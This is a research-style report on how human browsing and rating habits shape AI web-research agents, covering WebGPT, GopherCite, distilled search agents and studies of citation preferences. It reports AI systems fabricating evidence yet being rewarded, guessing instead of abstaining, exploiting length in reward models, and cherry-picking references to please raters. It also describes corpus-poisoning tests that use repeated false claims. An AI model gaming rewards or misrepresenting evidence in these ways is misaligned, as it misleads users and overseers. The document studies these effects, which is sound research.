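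The same distinction applies to search habits. A model that opens the first result because demonstrators did so is imitating them successfully, and more recordings of the same people would strengthen the habit. If it tries to open a link that doesn't exist, it has failed to imitate them, and more recordings should make the error rarer. Developers could therefore tell which kind of fault they have by adding similar demonstrations and checking whether it becomes rarer.

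Ratings can encourage falsehoods too, especially when raters check only whether an answer's sources support it. Nakano and colleagues had raters judge answers by their references because this is easier than judging whether a claim is true, and raters agree more often. But they warn that this method encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence.

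Suppose eight studies find that a supplement doesn't work and two find that it does. An answer recommending the supplement could quote the two favorable studies accurately, and a rater who checked only whether the citations supported the claims would find nothing wrong. An answer that reported all ten studies could score no higher on support, and might score lower overall if raters dislike hedging. The rater would have to search for the missing studies to notice the omission. Nakano and colleagues suggest debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim.

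### When averaging removes a habit

Copying many people can also make a model better than any of them. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chess games between players below a certain rating, then varied the temperature, which controls how often a model takes its less likely options. At a temperature of 1, a model follows the probabilities it learned, and in their theory it can't beat the best demonstrator on average. Near 0, it almost always takes the most likely action, and the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

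Low temperature works like a majority vote. Weak players blunder in different positions, so most of them find the good move in any given one. This only works if people make different mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them, probably because their moves varied less. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) tested the idea with simulated experts who made independent errors and each got only 20% of the facts right. A model trained on 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature.

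Copying demonstrators at low temperature would remove a habit that few of them share, such as one person's fondness for an obscure site, but strengthen a common one, such as trust in top results. In the earlier example, the health blog came first on the page and the institute third. If 40% of demonstrators open the third result and the other 60% spread evenly over six others, a low-temperature model will nearly always open the third. If those 60% all open the first, the model will nearly always open the first instead of the experts' choice. The Dublin students often clicked Google's tenth result first when it appeared at the top, and a model copying them at low temperature might do so almost every time.

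### When checking answers removes a habit

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers should filter out shortcuts better. If the health blog gives a wrong answer, a model that opens the blog half the time would soon learn to open the institute's page instead. But a model that learned only from novices might never open the third result, and would then have no success to learn from. As Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) point out in *EchoSpec*, reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does some of the time.

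For training to remove the habit, the habit must also lead the model to wrong answers during training. Yang and colleagues tested search agents on a collection of Wikipedia passages to which they had added reworded copies of a false claim, leaving the passage with the right answer in place. Eight copies overturned 61% of the answers that an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, had previously got right, and 66% for Search-R1, an agent made from that model by reinforcement learning on exact answers. Search-R1's training on ordinary questions had never penalized it for believing a repeated claim.

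Search-R1 also searched less when the copies were present, whether they repeated a true claim or a false one. This looks like the human shortcut of accepting a claim once sources agree, but it doesn't prove that the agent learned the shortcut from people. Search-R1's training rewarded any correct answer, however little the agent had checked, which could also have taught it to search less.

The same reward discourages a model from answering "I don't know." If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and then removed the passages containing the answers, it abstained on 3 to 14% of questions, down from 47% before training. If a wrong answer instead loses λ points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ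 / (1 + λ). With λ = 3, the model should answer only if that chance is above 75%.

A model can also reach a right answer after a bad search. *SOAR* (2026) describes cases in which Search-R1 failed to find the evidence it needed, made some up and still answered correctly, so training would have rewarded the fabrication. *Search-G1* (2026) notes that the final answer can't show whether a model used what it found or searched needlessly and answered from memory. Training on answers alone can also leave a model with faults that have little to do with people's habits, such as sending the same query repeatedly or writing search commands that don't work, both of which *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) lists.

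How well checking answers removes a habit therefore depends on the training questions. Trust in top results should weaken if the first result is often wrong, but with an ordinary search engine and ordinary questions, it will mostly be rewarded. A preference for familiar sites should weaken if they mislead the model more than others do, but it can persist if they are equally accurate, because it doesn't lower the score. The length of a reference list doesn't affect a score based only on the final answer.

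Developers can score the citations as well. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) break each training question into the separate facts needed to answer it. A correct answer earns extra reward for each fact that its cited pages support and that connects to the conclusion. Their larger model got 24.8% of questions right on BrowseComp, a difficult search test, compared with 18.9% for the same model trained on final answers alone. They count at most 20 cited pages per answer, so that a model can't raise its score by citing everything it finds. Another language model decides whether the pages support each fact, so its biases could affect the reward. The method also rewards only supporting evidence, so it would give no credit for finding the eight studies that contradict the other two.

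## What developers' training records show

WebGPT, from 2021, is still the best-documented case of people teaching a model to research the web. It ran on GPT-3, and developers have since replaced almost every part of its training. But Nakano and colleagues describe what the demonstrators and raters saw, what OpenAI asked of them and how the model behaved afterwards, so readers can look for the points where people's habits could have entered the model.

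### WebGPT's browser

At each step, WebGPT received a written summary that included the question, the part of the current page it had scrolled to and its past actions. It then had to issue one command, which could be to search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back or stop. Quoting a passage saved it with the page's title and domain name. Once the model stopped, or reached a limit on actions or quoted text, it wrote its answer from the saved passages.

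OpenAI says in its post about the system that the prototype "copies how humans research answers to questions online". The human demonstrators used a graphical version of the model's browser, with almost the same information and commands as the model, rather than browsing as they would at home. This browser had no tabs, so a demonstrator who wanted to check a site the way Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers did would have had to run a new search and then return to the site.

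The browser hid most of a page's layout but showed the domain of any link to another site. Saved passages still showed their domains in the answering stage. A demonstrator who favored familiar sites could therefore see their names when choosing what to open, and a model learning from her had the same names in its input.

OpenAI removed all results and links from Reddit and Quora to keep the model from copying answers posted there. Demonstrators therefore could not choose or reject those two sites, so the absence of Reddit and Quora citations in WebGPT's answers is not evidence of the demonstrators' preferences. OpenAI also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

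Demonstrators had an advantage over the model because they remembered the pages they had read, while the model had only its saved passages and a list of its past actions. If a person left a page because it contradicted something she had read five minutes earlier, the model's input might include her leaving but not her reason.

### The people who demonstrated

OpenAI collected 6,209 demonstrations. About 92% answered questions from ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The demonstrations took about 15 minutes each on average, or roughly 1,550 hours of browsing in total.

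The demonstrators and raters were 56 contractors, ten hired through the freelancing site Upwork and 46 through the data company Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Nakano and colleagues gave them a video and a detailed instruction document, put them through a paid trial and checked their work. They paid by the hour instead of by the task, which gave contractors less reason to rush.

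OpenAI's instructions to contractors emphasized that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references. The researchers made difficult judgment calls about how to rate a source's trustworthiness, and they did not expect everyone to agree with them. If the recordings favor universities over blogs, a model would learn that preference even though it may have come from the instructions rather than the contractors' own habits.

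Five contractors supplied about half of WebGPT's data, counting demonstrations and comparisons together. The researchers don't report how the five divided their time between the two. If they also made half of the demonstrations, each recorded about 600 searches on average, or a tenth of everything the model imitated. One person's preference for a particular encyclopedia could then show up in the model's behavior. The model ran at a temperature of 0.8, which is probably too high for averaging to remove such a quirk.

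### How raters compared answers

OpenAI also collected 21,548 comparisons, nearly all of them on ELI5 questions. Each took about ten minutes. The full procedure had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it made no sense or should not have an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relied on.
4. Mark how relevant each claim was and how well supported.
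5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers for unsupported and irrelevant information, for usefulness and for coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and say which answer was more useful overall.

Only the last rating was used in training, and OpenAI treated "much better" and "better" as the same. For most of the project, contractors could also skip every step except the last in nine out of ten comparisons. The training data therefore showed which answer won, but not whether it won because it had better sources or because it read more smoothly. Nakano and colleagues also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its predictions of the raters' choices.

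The instructions ranked the factors that should count in the final rating. Unsupported information came first, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question. Helpful extra information, coherence and citation errors ranked lower, and irrelevant information usually came last. The number of references was not on the list, so any preference for long reference lists would have come from the raters themselves.

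Raters judged whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to research whether it was true. Accepting common knowledge without a citation is reasonable for facts like the color of the sky, but it can also let misconceptions through. A rater who believes that people use only a tenth of their brains could accept that claim without a source.

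Two raters agreed 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called a tie. Raters who chose at random would agree roughly half the time. Raters and researchers agreed 74% of the time. These figures measure consistency, which a shared habit would raise. For example, if everyone trusted answers that cited a government website, they would agree more often, whether or not the answers were right.

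### What the training achieved

The best WebGPT model combined behavior cloning with best-of-64 sampling. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. This comparison used the same procedure and criteria as the training data, so it shows that the model learned to satisfy raters who applied those criteria. OpenAI describes the two sets of answers as similar in factual accuracy.

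Contractors preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers hired new contractors for this comparison, gave them only brief instructions, and told them to look up any claim they doubted. The researchers also removed all citations from WebGPT's answers, so the preference can't have come from visible references.

Selection by the reward model accounts for much of the result. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the cloned model's 68% of the time and to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that raters would have preferred the cloned model's answers to the demonstrators' only about 37% of the time. This estimate is rough, because real preferences don't always fit the model. It suggests that cloning produced somewhat worse answers than the demonstrators wrote, and that selecting answers by the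 raters' preferences then put the system ahead. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less, with raters preferring its answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time.

Cloning still taught the model something useful. Nakano and colleagues tested the cloned model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, using a second copy of GPT-3 to extract short answers from the cloned model's responses. Together, the two models got 69.5% right, compared with 58.7% for a GPT-3 trained in the same way without WebGPT's help.

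On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, 75% of the best model's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. That was better than GPT-3 but worse than people. About 3% of answers across the three model sizes were empty because of a mistake in shortening them, and these empty answers counted as true. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, the model replied that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

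The researchers found that WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sites in this test. They attribute its overall improvement to Bing's filtering and to their instructions about sources, and its use of unreliable sites to questions unlike those on ELI5. OpenAI concludes that the model did not learn much of the nuance in those instructions. A model could learn from demonstrations which sites people usually quote on everyday questions without learning what makes a site reliable.

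### Leading questions and American weddings

The researchers also tested whether WebGPT accepted the assumptions in a question. They took ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, and wrote a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each, 60 in all. For the moon landing, the neutral question was when it happened, and the affirming question was why the government faked it. Three sizes of WebGPT answered every question.

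Questions that affirmed a false belief tended to get more inaccurate answers, though Nakano and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. They found no clear evidence that a question's wording changed whether the model endorsed the belief. All three models rejected false beliefs more often than they affirmed them, and this tendency was stronger in the larger models. OpenAI's statement that the model "tends to reinforce the existing beliefs of users" is therefore stronger than this experiment supports.

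If the effect is real, it could have several causes. A model that puts the question's wording into its query will get pages that share the question's assumption. Demonstrators may have searched that way too, and GPT-3 may already have tended to accept a question's premise before it was trained to use the browser. The experiment tested only finished models, so it can't distinguish between these causes.

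The 64 answers about weddings narrow the possible causes slightly further. The cloned model tended toward American weddings before the reward model selected any answers, so the raters' comparisons can't have played much part, although OpenAI did use reward scores to decide how long to train the cloned model. When asked specifically about a Vietnamese wedding, the model usually described one, so it had access to the information but didn't offer it unprompted. Eight answers acknowledged that there is no standard wedding, but two of them meant no standard *American* wedding. One of those two got the reward model's highest score of all 64, so selecting the highest-scoring answer would have kept the American viewpoint, though a single answer can't show that the reward model favored it.

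### What the WebGPT record leaves open

The researchers warn that rating answers by their references encourages a model to cherry-pick, and they report early signs of this in WebGPT's habit of accepting a question's assumptions. They expect the problem to grow as models become more capable and questions more subjective. But they did not compare the references WebGPT chose with the evidence it passed over, so the record doesn't show how often it cherry-picked or whether the ratings caused it to.

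No experiment separated the demonstrators' habits from those of GPT-3 or from the effects of Bing's ranking. One test would have been to train two models to imitate recordings from different contractors and see whether the models differed as the contractors did. Another would have been to shuffle Bing's results while people were recording. Training different base models on the same demonstrations would have shown how much the starting model mattered.

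OpenAI released 19,578 of the comparisons, which other researchers have since reanalyzed. Each contains the question, the answers, the quoted passages with their page titles and domains, and the strength of the preference. OpenAI did not release the demonstrations with the comparisons, so outsiders can study which sources appear in the answers but not which results people clicked, skipped or abandoned.

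OpenAI surveyed contractors who had completed at least 32 tasks and asked whether they had come up with shortcuts to work faster and, if so, what they were. Almost all of them had to write a reply. The paper reports that most contractors enjoyed the job and felt fairly paid, but it omits their replies about shortcuts, which would be the most direct evidence of which habits OpenAI had recorded.

### GopherCite: ratings without demonstrations

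A few months after WebGPT, DeepMind showed that a model could learn to cite sources without copying any human searches. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The researchers considered human demonstrations too expensive, so they showed Gopher a few examples of an answer with a supporting quotation and had it write tens of thousands more. Contractors picked out the good ones, and about 5,000 became the first training set.

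GopherCite sent the user's question to Google unchanged and took the top results, so it made none of the choices a person makes while browsing. The model then wrote up to 64 answers, each based on one of the retrieved pages, and a reward model chose among them. Because the system went through the pages in turn, the model could not favor the first. Google's ranking still mattered, since pages outside the top results could not be used.

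The reward model learned people's preferences from 33,242 rated pairs of answers. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation supported it, then chose the answer they preferred. Menick and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons. This made the ratings more consistent, but it also meant the reward model learned the researchers' tastes through people who shared them. One rater said that two answers often contained much the same information in different words, which made it hard to say which was more credible.

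The reward model received the quotation and the title of its page but not the rest of the document, so its scores couldn't account for a retraction in the next paragraph. The system also gave the language model pages from any source without checking their reliability. Menick and colleagues rejected a list of approved sites as a solution because even good sources contain errors and no list would cover every subject.

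GopherCite did well by its own standard. Raters found 80% of its answers to a set of short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to ELI5 questions. But meeting that standard didn't guarantee that an answer was true. On TruthfulQA, raters accepted 59% of the answers as plausible and supported, while only 22% were true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. An accurate answer would have been hard to support, because few web pages say that energy drinks don't give people wings.

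WebGPT scored 75% for truth, and GopherCite scored 22%. WebGPT's raters had instructions to consider how trustworthy the references were, which may have helped. The systems also differed in their base models, search engines and search methods, so the gap can't be credited to the instructions alone.

### Deep research: training on results

By 2025, OpenAI was training a research agent mainly by grading its results. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the agent, which was built on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. It learned to search, click, scroll and read files through reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Some tasks had a known answer, and the more open-ended ones came with a rubric, or list of criteria. Another model graded each response against the answer or the rubric.

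WebGPT's training began with people showing the model how to use a browser. By contrast, the model behind OpenAI's deep research learned through reinforcement learning to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it found, according to *Introducing deep research*. Two leaders of the project, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, explained this approach in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Fulford said that nobody could script in advance how a search should respond to what it turns up. In Tobin's view, models usually find better solutions than people write for them.

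People still influence such a system through the tasks and the grading. Fulford said the team collected hard browsing tasks and trained the model on them, and Tobin considered data quality one of the keys to success. The system card does not identify who wrote the tasks or rubrics, or describe the rubrics' criteria. If a rubric rewarded citing official bodies, the model would learn to cite them, much as it might have from a demonstrator who preferred them. The grading model could also introduce its own biases.

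The team also tried to make sure during training that citations were correct, but Fulford acknowledged that the model could still rely on a source that wasn't the most trustworthy. WebGPT had the same weakness. Because the two systems were trained so differently, WebGPT may not have learned it from its demonstrators.

### When the demonstrator is another model

Independent researchers have published many recipes for training search agents in 2026, and in most of them the example searches come from a stronger model, called a teacher. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) shows how closely this resembles WebGPT's training. The researchers gave Kimi K2.5, an open model, questions with known answers and let it search. They kept the runs that reached the correct answer and followed the tool-use rules, then trained a new model on them by behavior cloning, with Kimi K2.5 in place of WebGPT's contractors.

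Four other recipes use model-written searches in similar ways: *OffSeeker* (2026), *REDSearcher* (2026), *T-Search* (2026) and *RACE* (2026).

| Recipe | Example searches | Training after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| *OffSeeker* | 33,000 synthetic searches | DPO on 21,000 preference pairs |
| *REDSearcher* | Synthetic searches filtered for correctness | Reinforcement learning |
| *T-Search* | Searches by the model GLM-5.1 | Reinforcement learning on separate questions |
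| *RACE* | 12,000 searches by the model Qwen3.7-Plus | None |

None of these agents learned to search from recordings of people. Any human search habits they have must have arrived indirectly, and the teacher model is an obvious route. If Kimi K2.5 tends to open the first result and its search still ends in the right answer, the filter keeps the run, and the new model learns to open the first result too. *UNIBROWSE* notes that imitation at this stage neither directly penalizes inefficient searching nor rewards recovery from a mistake.

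Training records of this kind would establish that the new model got the habit from its teacher, Kimi K2.5, but not where Kimi K2.5 got it. Kimi K2.5 might have learned it from human writing, human recordings, rewards for quick answers, or an earlier teacher model. Habits become harder to trace back to any person with each generation of models.

Reinforcement learning can weaken the habits a model copies from its teacher, depending on the training questions. *T-Search* favors questions about little-known subjects, checks them for shortcuts and looks for any that a search agent solves too easily. A model that relies on the first result or the most famous site should do worse on these questions. *RACE* has no reinforcement learning stage, so nothing later in training tested any habits its agent copied from Qwen3.7-Plus.

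Some researchers train agents without having them imitate searches. *OpenResearcher* (2026) supplied 16 model-written searches for each of 6,102 questions. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the questions but kept the searches out of the agent's input. The agent was rewarded for giving exactly the right answer, with a bonus of 0.1 for putting it in the proper format. It got no credit for searching as a person or a teacher would.

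### What people still supply

People's clicks can still influence an agent through the search engine, as with *REDSearcher*, which uses Google. The teacher in *OpenResearcher* instead searched a fixed collection of about 15 million web documents, so Google's live ranking didn't affect the training searches. Some human influence remained, because the researchers had found 10,000 documents containing the needed evidence in an earlier round of online searches, and people wrote much of the web.

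Agents' commands also have a human history. The teacher in *OpenResearcher* could search, open a page or find text within it, and these commands closely match the core of what WebGPT's human contractors could do. They suit someone who works through one list of results and one page at a time. An agent could in principle research in ways no person would, such as reading all the results at once, but its tools make it easiest to work as a person does.

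*REDSearcher* shows how a design choice can also weaken the human habit of checking a source's credibility. When its agent opens a page, another model typically summarizes it based on what the agent is looking for. The summary may leave out the list of references or the "About" page that a human reader would notice. An agent trained on such summaries would see fewer signs of credibility and have less chance of learning to check who runs a site.

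Open recipes have one large advantage over WebGPT's record. *Glasseek* (2026) released the program that builds its training data, the data itself, the training code and the finished models. Anyone with enough computing power could remove the searches where the first result was opened, retrain the model and see whether its behavior changed. That would meet the fourth condition for an inherited habit, at least for habits learned from those searches. Tracing such a habit back to people would require the same access to the teacher model's training.

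### Recordings of people using computers

Human demonstrations now matter most for teaching models to operate a computer. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent that looks at a screen and uses a cursor and keyboard. The agent's training data included demonstrations of human trainers solving tasks on a computer. Supervised learning taught it to read the screen and click accurately, while reinforcement learning taught it to reason, correct its errors and adapt to surprises. The demonstrations therefore mainly teach mechanics, but any recording of someone solving a task also includes that person's choices about where to click.

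Developers are starting to build models that both operate a computer and research the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a single model that combines deep research's ability to investigate a question with Operator's ability to use a visual browser. If developers train such a model on recordings of people clicking through websites to teach it about buttons and menus, it could also pick up those people's habits of choosing sources. Training on WebChain and MolmoWeb, the large public collections of human browsing, could have the same effect.

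In 2026, Meta tried to record ordinary work on a much larger scale through a program called the Model Capability Initiative. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) recounts that in April, Meta told its American staff it would log the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on their work computers and take screenshots. Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers, such as how they navigate dropdown menus.

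More than 1,500 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's program to record their keystrokes. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month, it paused the program after sensitive data became visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) still described the program as suspended.

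Recordings like these would come closer than WebGPT's to people's ordinary search habits, including the careless ones. Nobody would have told the employees to look for trustworthy references, and they would have been using real browsers with tabs, bookmarks and the sites they visit every day. However, The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that some staff saw the program as surveillance, and people who feel watched may search differently. Token Runner found contradictory accounts of whether Meta had trained any model on the recordings before it stopped.

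## What human raters reward in answers with citations

Researchers can now analyze tens of thousands of newer comparisons in addition to those OpenAI released from WebGPT. Each comparison records which answer was preferred but not why, so researchers look for features that preferred answers share. Length is the main complication, because raters tend to prefer longer answers, which also have room for more citations.

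### Length in WebGPT's comparisons

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the WebGPT comparisons, starting from the small open model Llama-7B. WebGPT's raters had chosen the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, slightly more than chance. The reward model's scores were more strongly tied to length. Within sets of eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

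Reinforcement learning against this reward model lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Singhal and colleagues compared the scores of answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to 156 tokens long. Simulated raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained on the learned reward. The raters were language models, which may themselves favor long answers. But the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, so the raters weren't judging by length alone.

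The reward model seems to exaggerate the preference for longer answers because length is easy to learn. It learned little from most of the comparisons. In those it predicted most confidently, the longer answer had usually won, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation with length, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Adding pairs in which any answer to the question beat a good answer to a different question halved the correlation and left accuracy at 62.5%.

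Singhal and colleagues studied answer length, not references. But a reward model can detect a long reference list about as easily as a long answer, so if raters slightly prefer citations, the model could exaggerate that preference in the same way.

### Separating citations from length

Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 58% of the time when both have the same number of citations, and the answer with more citations 55% of the time when both are the same length. If the two preferences add up in log odds, raters will choose an answer that is both longer and has more citations about 63% of the time. An analyst who looked only at such pairs and ignored length would attribute the whole 63% to citations.

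A regression can estimate both effects together. It extends the Bradley–Terry model and finds the values that best predict all the votes:

log odds that A beats B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in citations)

Here γ₂ is the change in the log odds when A gains citations and the lengths stay the same. Estimating it requires pairs in which length and citation count don't rise together, such as a short answer with many citations against a long one with few. If long answers always had more citations, no regression could separate the two effects. The strength terms account for each model's general quality, so γ₂ isn't inflated just because the best model happens to cite a lot.

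The regression can't adjust for variables the analyst leaves out. If a model finds more sources for the questions it answers well, the regression will attribute some of the raters' preference for good answers to the citations.

### What a crowd prefers

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where anyone could ask two unnamed search models a question and vote for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact. The votes record personal preference rather than correctness. Three experts judged 100 of the answer pairs and agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties.

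Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations (coefficient 0.209) and longer answers (0.334). The coefficients apply to normalized differences, so one unit is not one citation. In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit lead in citations would give an answer a 55% chance of winning, and a one-unit lead in length would give it a 58% chance. The effect of citations was largest for questions that asked for analysis and was not significant for practical guidance, such as help with fixing software.

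Miroyan and colleagues appear to have estimated these two coefficients in separate regressions, so the 0.209 may include some of the effect of length. Arena, which hosts the website, had earlier analyzed about 7,000 votes. Length and citation count had coefficients of 0.255 and 0.234 when Arena tested them separately, and both remained significant when it controlled for length, citations and types of site together. Differences between the models also help separate the two effects, since Perplexity's cited the most sources while Google's tended to write the longest answers. The crowd's preference for citations is therefore not just a preference for long answers.

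To find out whether voters cared if citations were accurate, Miroyan and colleagues sampled about 800 conversations and retrieved the cited pages for 780. A Gemini model split each answer into claims and judged whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, while contradicting ones had no significant effect on votes. In some of the irrelevant cases, the page was on a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said, which a voter would usually have had to open the page to notice.

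This result is based on about 3% of the conversations and on a model's reading of the pages, although human experts checked some of its judgments. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational". A more thorough search could improve an answer in ways the regression doesn't measure and also lead to more citations of both kinds.

An experiment makes it more likely that the citations themselves sway people. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) had 4,927 US adults rate search results on nine questions, such as whether more gun control would lead to less crime. They randomly chose which participants saw reference links with an AI-generated answer. The links raised trust in the answer just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Participants rated one answer at a time instead of choosing between two, so the experiment doesn't show how often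 links would lead people to choose one answer over another.

In a 2023 study, AI search engines with less accurate citations tended to be rated more useful. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to four engines and had 34 people rate the answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations (89.5%) but the lowest usefulness rating (4.34 out of 5), while YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6%) and the highest rating (4.62). Across the four engines, the correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness was −0.96.

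Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern, so it doesn't show that people like bad citations. Bing Chat stayed closest to the wording of its sources, which kept its citations accurate but sometimes filled its answers with irrelevant material. The correlation also rests on only four engines, whose usefulness ratings differed by less than a third of a point. Still, the raters gave their highest marks to an engine whose citations fully supported only 11% of its sentences. They rated usefulness before checking the citations, as most users would.

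The Search Arena votes offer less evidence that people reward familiar names. After accounting for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that citing Wikipedia slightly lowered an answer's chances of winning (coefficient −0.071), while citing technology sites, community blogs or social media slightly raised them (0.057 to 0.073). They read some of the losing answers and suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad or not current enough for the question, such as one about sports news, so voters may have disliked the content rather than the name. In Arena's earlier analysis, no type of site had a significant effect once length and citation count were included.

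### What researchers prefer

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar voting site for questions about scientific literature. It began with 102 graduate students who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Their votes were more consistent than the crowd's. A second researcher in a similar field agreed with the original vote 82% of the time, and researchers who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their choice 94% of the time.

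The number of citations had a coefficient of only 0.039 on SciArena, about a fifth of the Search Arena figure. Unlike the Search Arena crowd, SciArena voters favored answers with supporting citations and marked down answers with irrelevant or contradicting ones. In a sample of 3,000 votes, the coefficient was 0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradicting ones.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked more closely at 12,249 of the SciArena votes. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which PhD-level annotators judged answers by two models. Their analysis treats the number of citations and the diversity of sources as separate features. They measure diversity by entropy:

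Diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2. Eight citations spread evenly over the same four papers also give 2, and eight citations to one paper give 0. So if an answer has more citations but the same diversity, the extra citations mostly go to papers it already cites.

Hou and colleagues also controlled for length and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. They used a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets effects vary between groups, which here were model pairs, subjects and question types. On SciArena, a lead of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The diversity effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval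 from 0.1 to 3.5 points.

ResearchQA's annotators showed the same pattern more strongly, at +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for the number of citations. They also penalized answers by 10.1 points when the citations didn't match the reference list. These figures are imprecise because they come from so few comparisons and only two models.

An answer that cites additional papers gains from greater diversity but loses from a higher count. If it is one standard deviation higher than the other answer on both, the two effects roughly add up to a loss of 1.8 points on SciArena but a gain of 5.2 on ResearchQA. These results therefore don't mean that researchers always prefer a shorter reference list.

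### Why the crowd and the researchers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the different controls in the regressions. Zhao and colleagues found a slightly positive effect of citation count on SciArena, while Hou and colleagues found a negative one in votes from the same site. Zhao and colleagues didn't separate new sources from repeated ones, so a positive effect of citing a new paper could hide a negative effect of citing the same one again. But the controls can't explain all of the disagreement, because the two voting sites also gave quite different results when both sets of researchers simply counted citations.

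A long citation list also meant different things on each site. Search Arena's models did their own searches, so an answer with more citations may have drawn on more evidence. One Perplexity model won 63.9% of its contests when set to retrieve more web content and 57.6% at the normal setting, although OpenAI's models showed no significant difference. SciArena gave both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers, so a longer list there meant only that a model had cited more of them or cited them more often.

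The voters' backgrounds probably mattered too. A researcher may recognize an irrelevant paper from its title, while someone asking about an unfamiliar subject would have to open it. Li and Aral found that reference links raised trust more among people with less education, which fits this explanation. A study could measure this effect by asking both groups to judge the same answers.

### When the rater is another model

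Developers often use language models as raters, so Hou and colleagues also had four open models judge the pairs of answers that people had judged. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose models, while Skywork's developers trained it to judge answers. The table shows how much a lead of one standard deviation changed an answer's chance of winning on SciArena, in percentage points. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

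| Rater | More diverse sources | More citations | Longer answer | More unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* | +9.2 |

All four models favored diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork penalized extra citations more than three times as heavily as the researchers did, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear preference. A developer's choice of judge could therefore determine whether a model learns to cite sparingly.

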